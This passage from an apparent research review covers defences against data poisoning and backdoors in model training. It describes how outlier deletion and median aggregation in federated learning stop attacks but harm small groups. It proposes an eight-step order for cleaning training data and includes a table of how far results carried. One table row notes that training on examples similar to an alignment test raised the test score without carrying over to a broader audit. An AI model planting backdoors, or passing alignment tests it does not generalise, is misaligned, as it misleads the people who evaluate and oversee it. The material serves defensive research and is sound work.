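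The conflict extends beyond deletion to federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data and a central server combines their updates. Taking the median of the updates instead of the mean protects against malicious parties, but it reduced worst-group accuracy by 23.7 points while average accuracy hardly changed.

Combining the two remedies didn't resolve the conflict. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues used EPIc to decide which examples Just Train Twice shouldn't repeat, reducing attack success below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by over 35 points. Defences that flag unusually easy examples wouldn't have this problem, but they can miss poison that is too rare for the model to learn quickly.

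Knowing the groups helps only if the labels are right. The poisoned Waterbirds images were landbirds on land labeled "waterbird", so a program that sorts images by label and background would put the roughly 48 poisoned images in the same group as the 56 real waterbirds on land. Group balancing would then give extra weight to a group that is 46% poisoned. But a person could check those 104 images in a few minutes and see that nearly half of the labels are wrong.

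### An order of operations

The safest order starts with steps that can't destroy evidence and ends with those that magnify errors. This order is inferred from separate experiments and has not itself been tested.

1. Save the raw data, the source of every example and the record of which values were missing.
2. Remove data with a bad provenance, such as files whose hashes don't match. Unlike an outlier filter, this doesn't single out rare examples.
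3. Build a reference set from a trusted source, with checked labels and enough examples of every group. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest that such a set could help a defence distinguish poison from small groups, though they haven't tested this and warn that it may be hard to collect. Keep a separate part of it for the final test.
4. Run the detectors for label errors and poison, but only flag examples. Compare the share flagged in each group, and have people inspect any group with an unusually high share.
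5. Correct the wrong labels and delete the confirmed poison.
6. Fit the imputation model on the cleaned records, so that planted or faulty ones don't influence the filled-in values. Keep the missingness indicators if the reasons for the gaps should stay the same.
7. Inspect every example in the smallest groups, or a large random sample if there are too many, then balance or reweight.
8. Run the whole procedure again on a copy of the data with a known backdoor planted in it. Measure attack success and worst-group accuracy on the resulting model.

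Doing step 7 before step 5 multiplies poisoned examples and label errors. Replacing steps 4 and 5 with automatic deletion may leave no small group to balance.

### How far each result carried

| Intervention | What it was tested on | How far the result carried |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a corpus with small models | 25 corpora, models up to 1 billion parameters | About 80% of pairwise choices held at the largest size |
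| The same, at a low learning rate | 23 versions of pretraining data, three model families | Rank correlation above 0.92 with a larger tuned model; effect on safety tests unknown |
| More diverse training images | CLIP and related image models | To several natural shifts, largely regardless of captions or loss function |
| Filtering out dangerous biology | Models with 6.9 billion parameters | Through heavy fine-tuning, but not to information supplied in use |
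| Numbers from a teacher with a trait | OpenAI models, Qwen, Gemma and Llama | Usually only to the same base model; in open models, only with matching prompts and LoRA |
| Examples similar to an alignment test | Claude Sonnet 4 | To the test, but not to a broader audit |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | Claude Sonnet 4 | To the test and the audit; scale not systematically tested |
| Adjusting imputations to the task | 36 data sets, one small network | Helped when at least half the test values were missing, but not under milder shifts in the missing rate |
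| Repeating hard examples | Waterbirds and CelebA | Helped small groups on clean data, but strengthened poison and label errors |
| Deleting outliers | Waterbirds and CelebA | Stopped most attacks, but harmed small groups |
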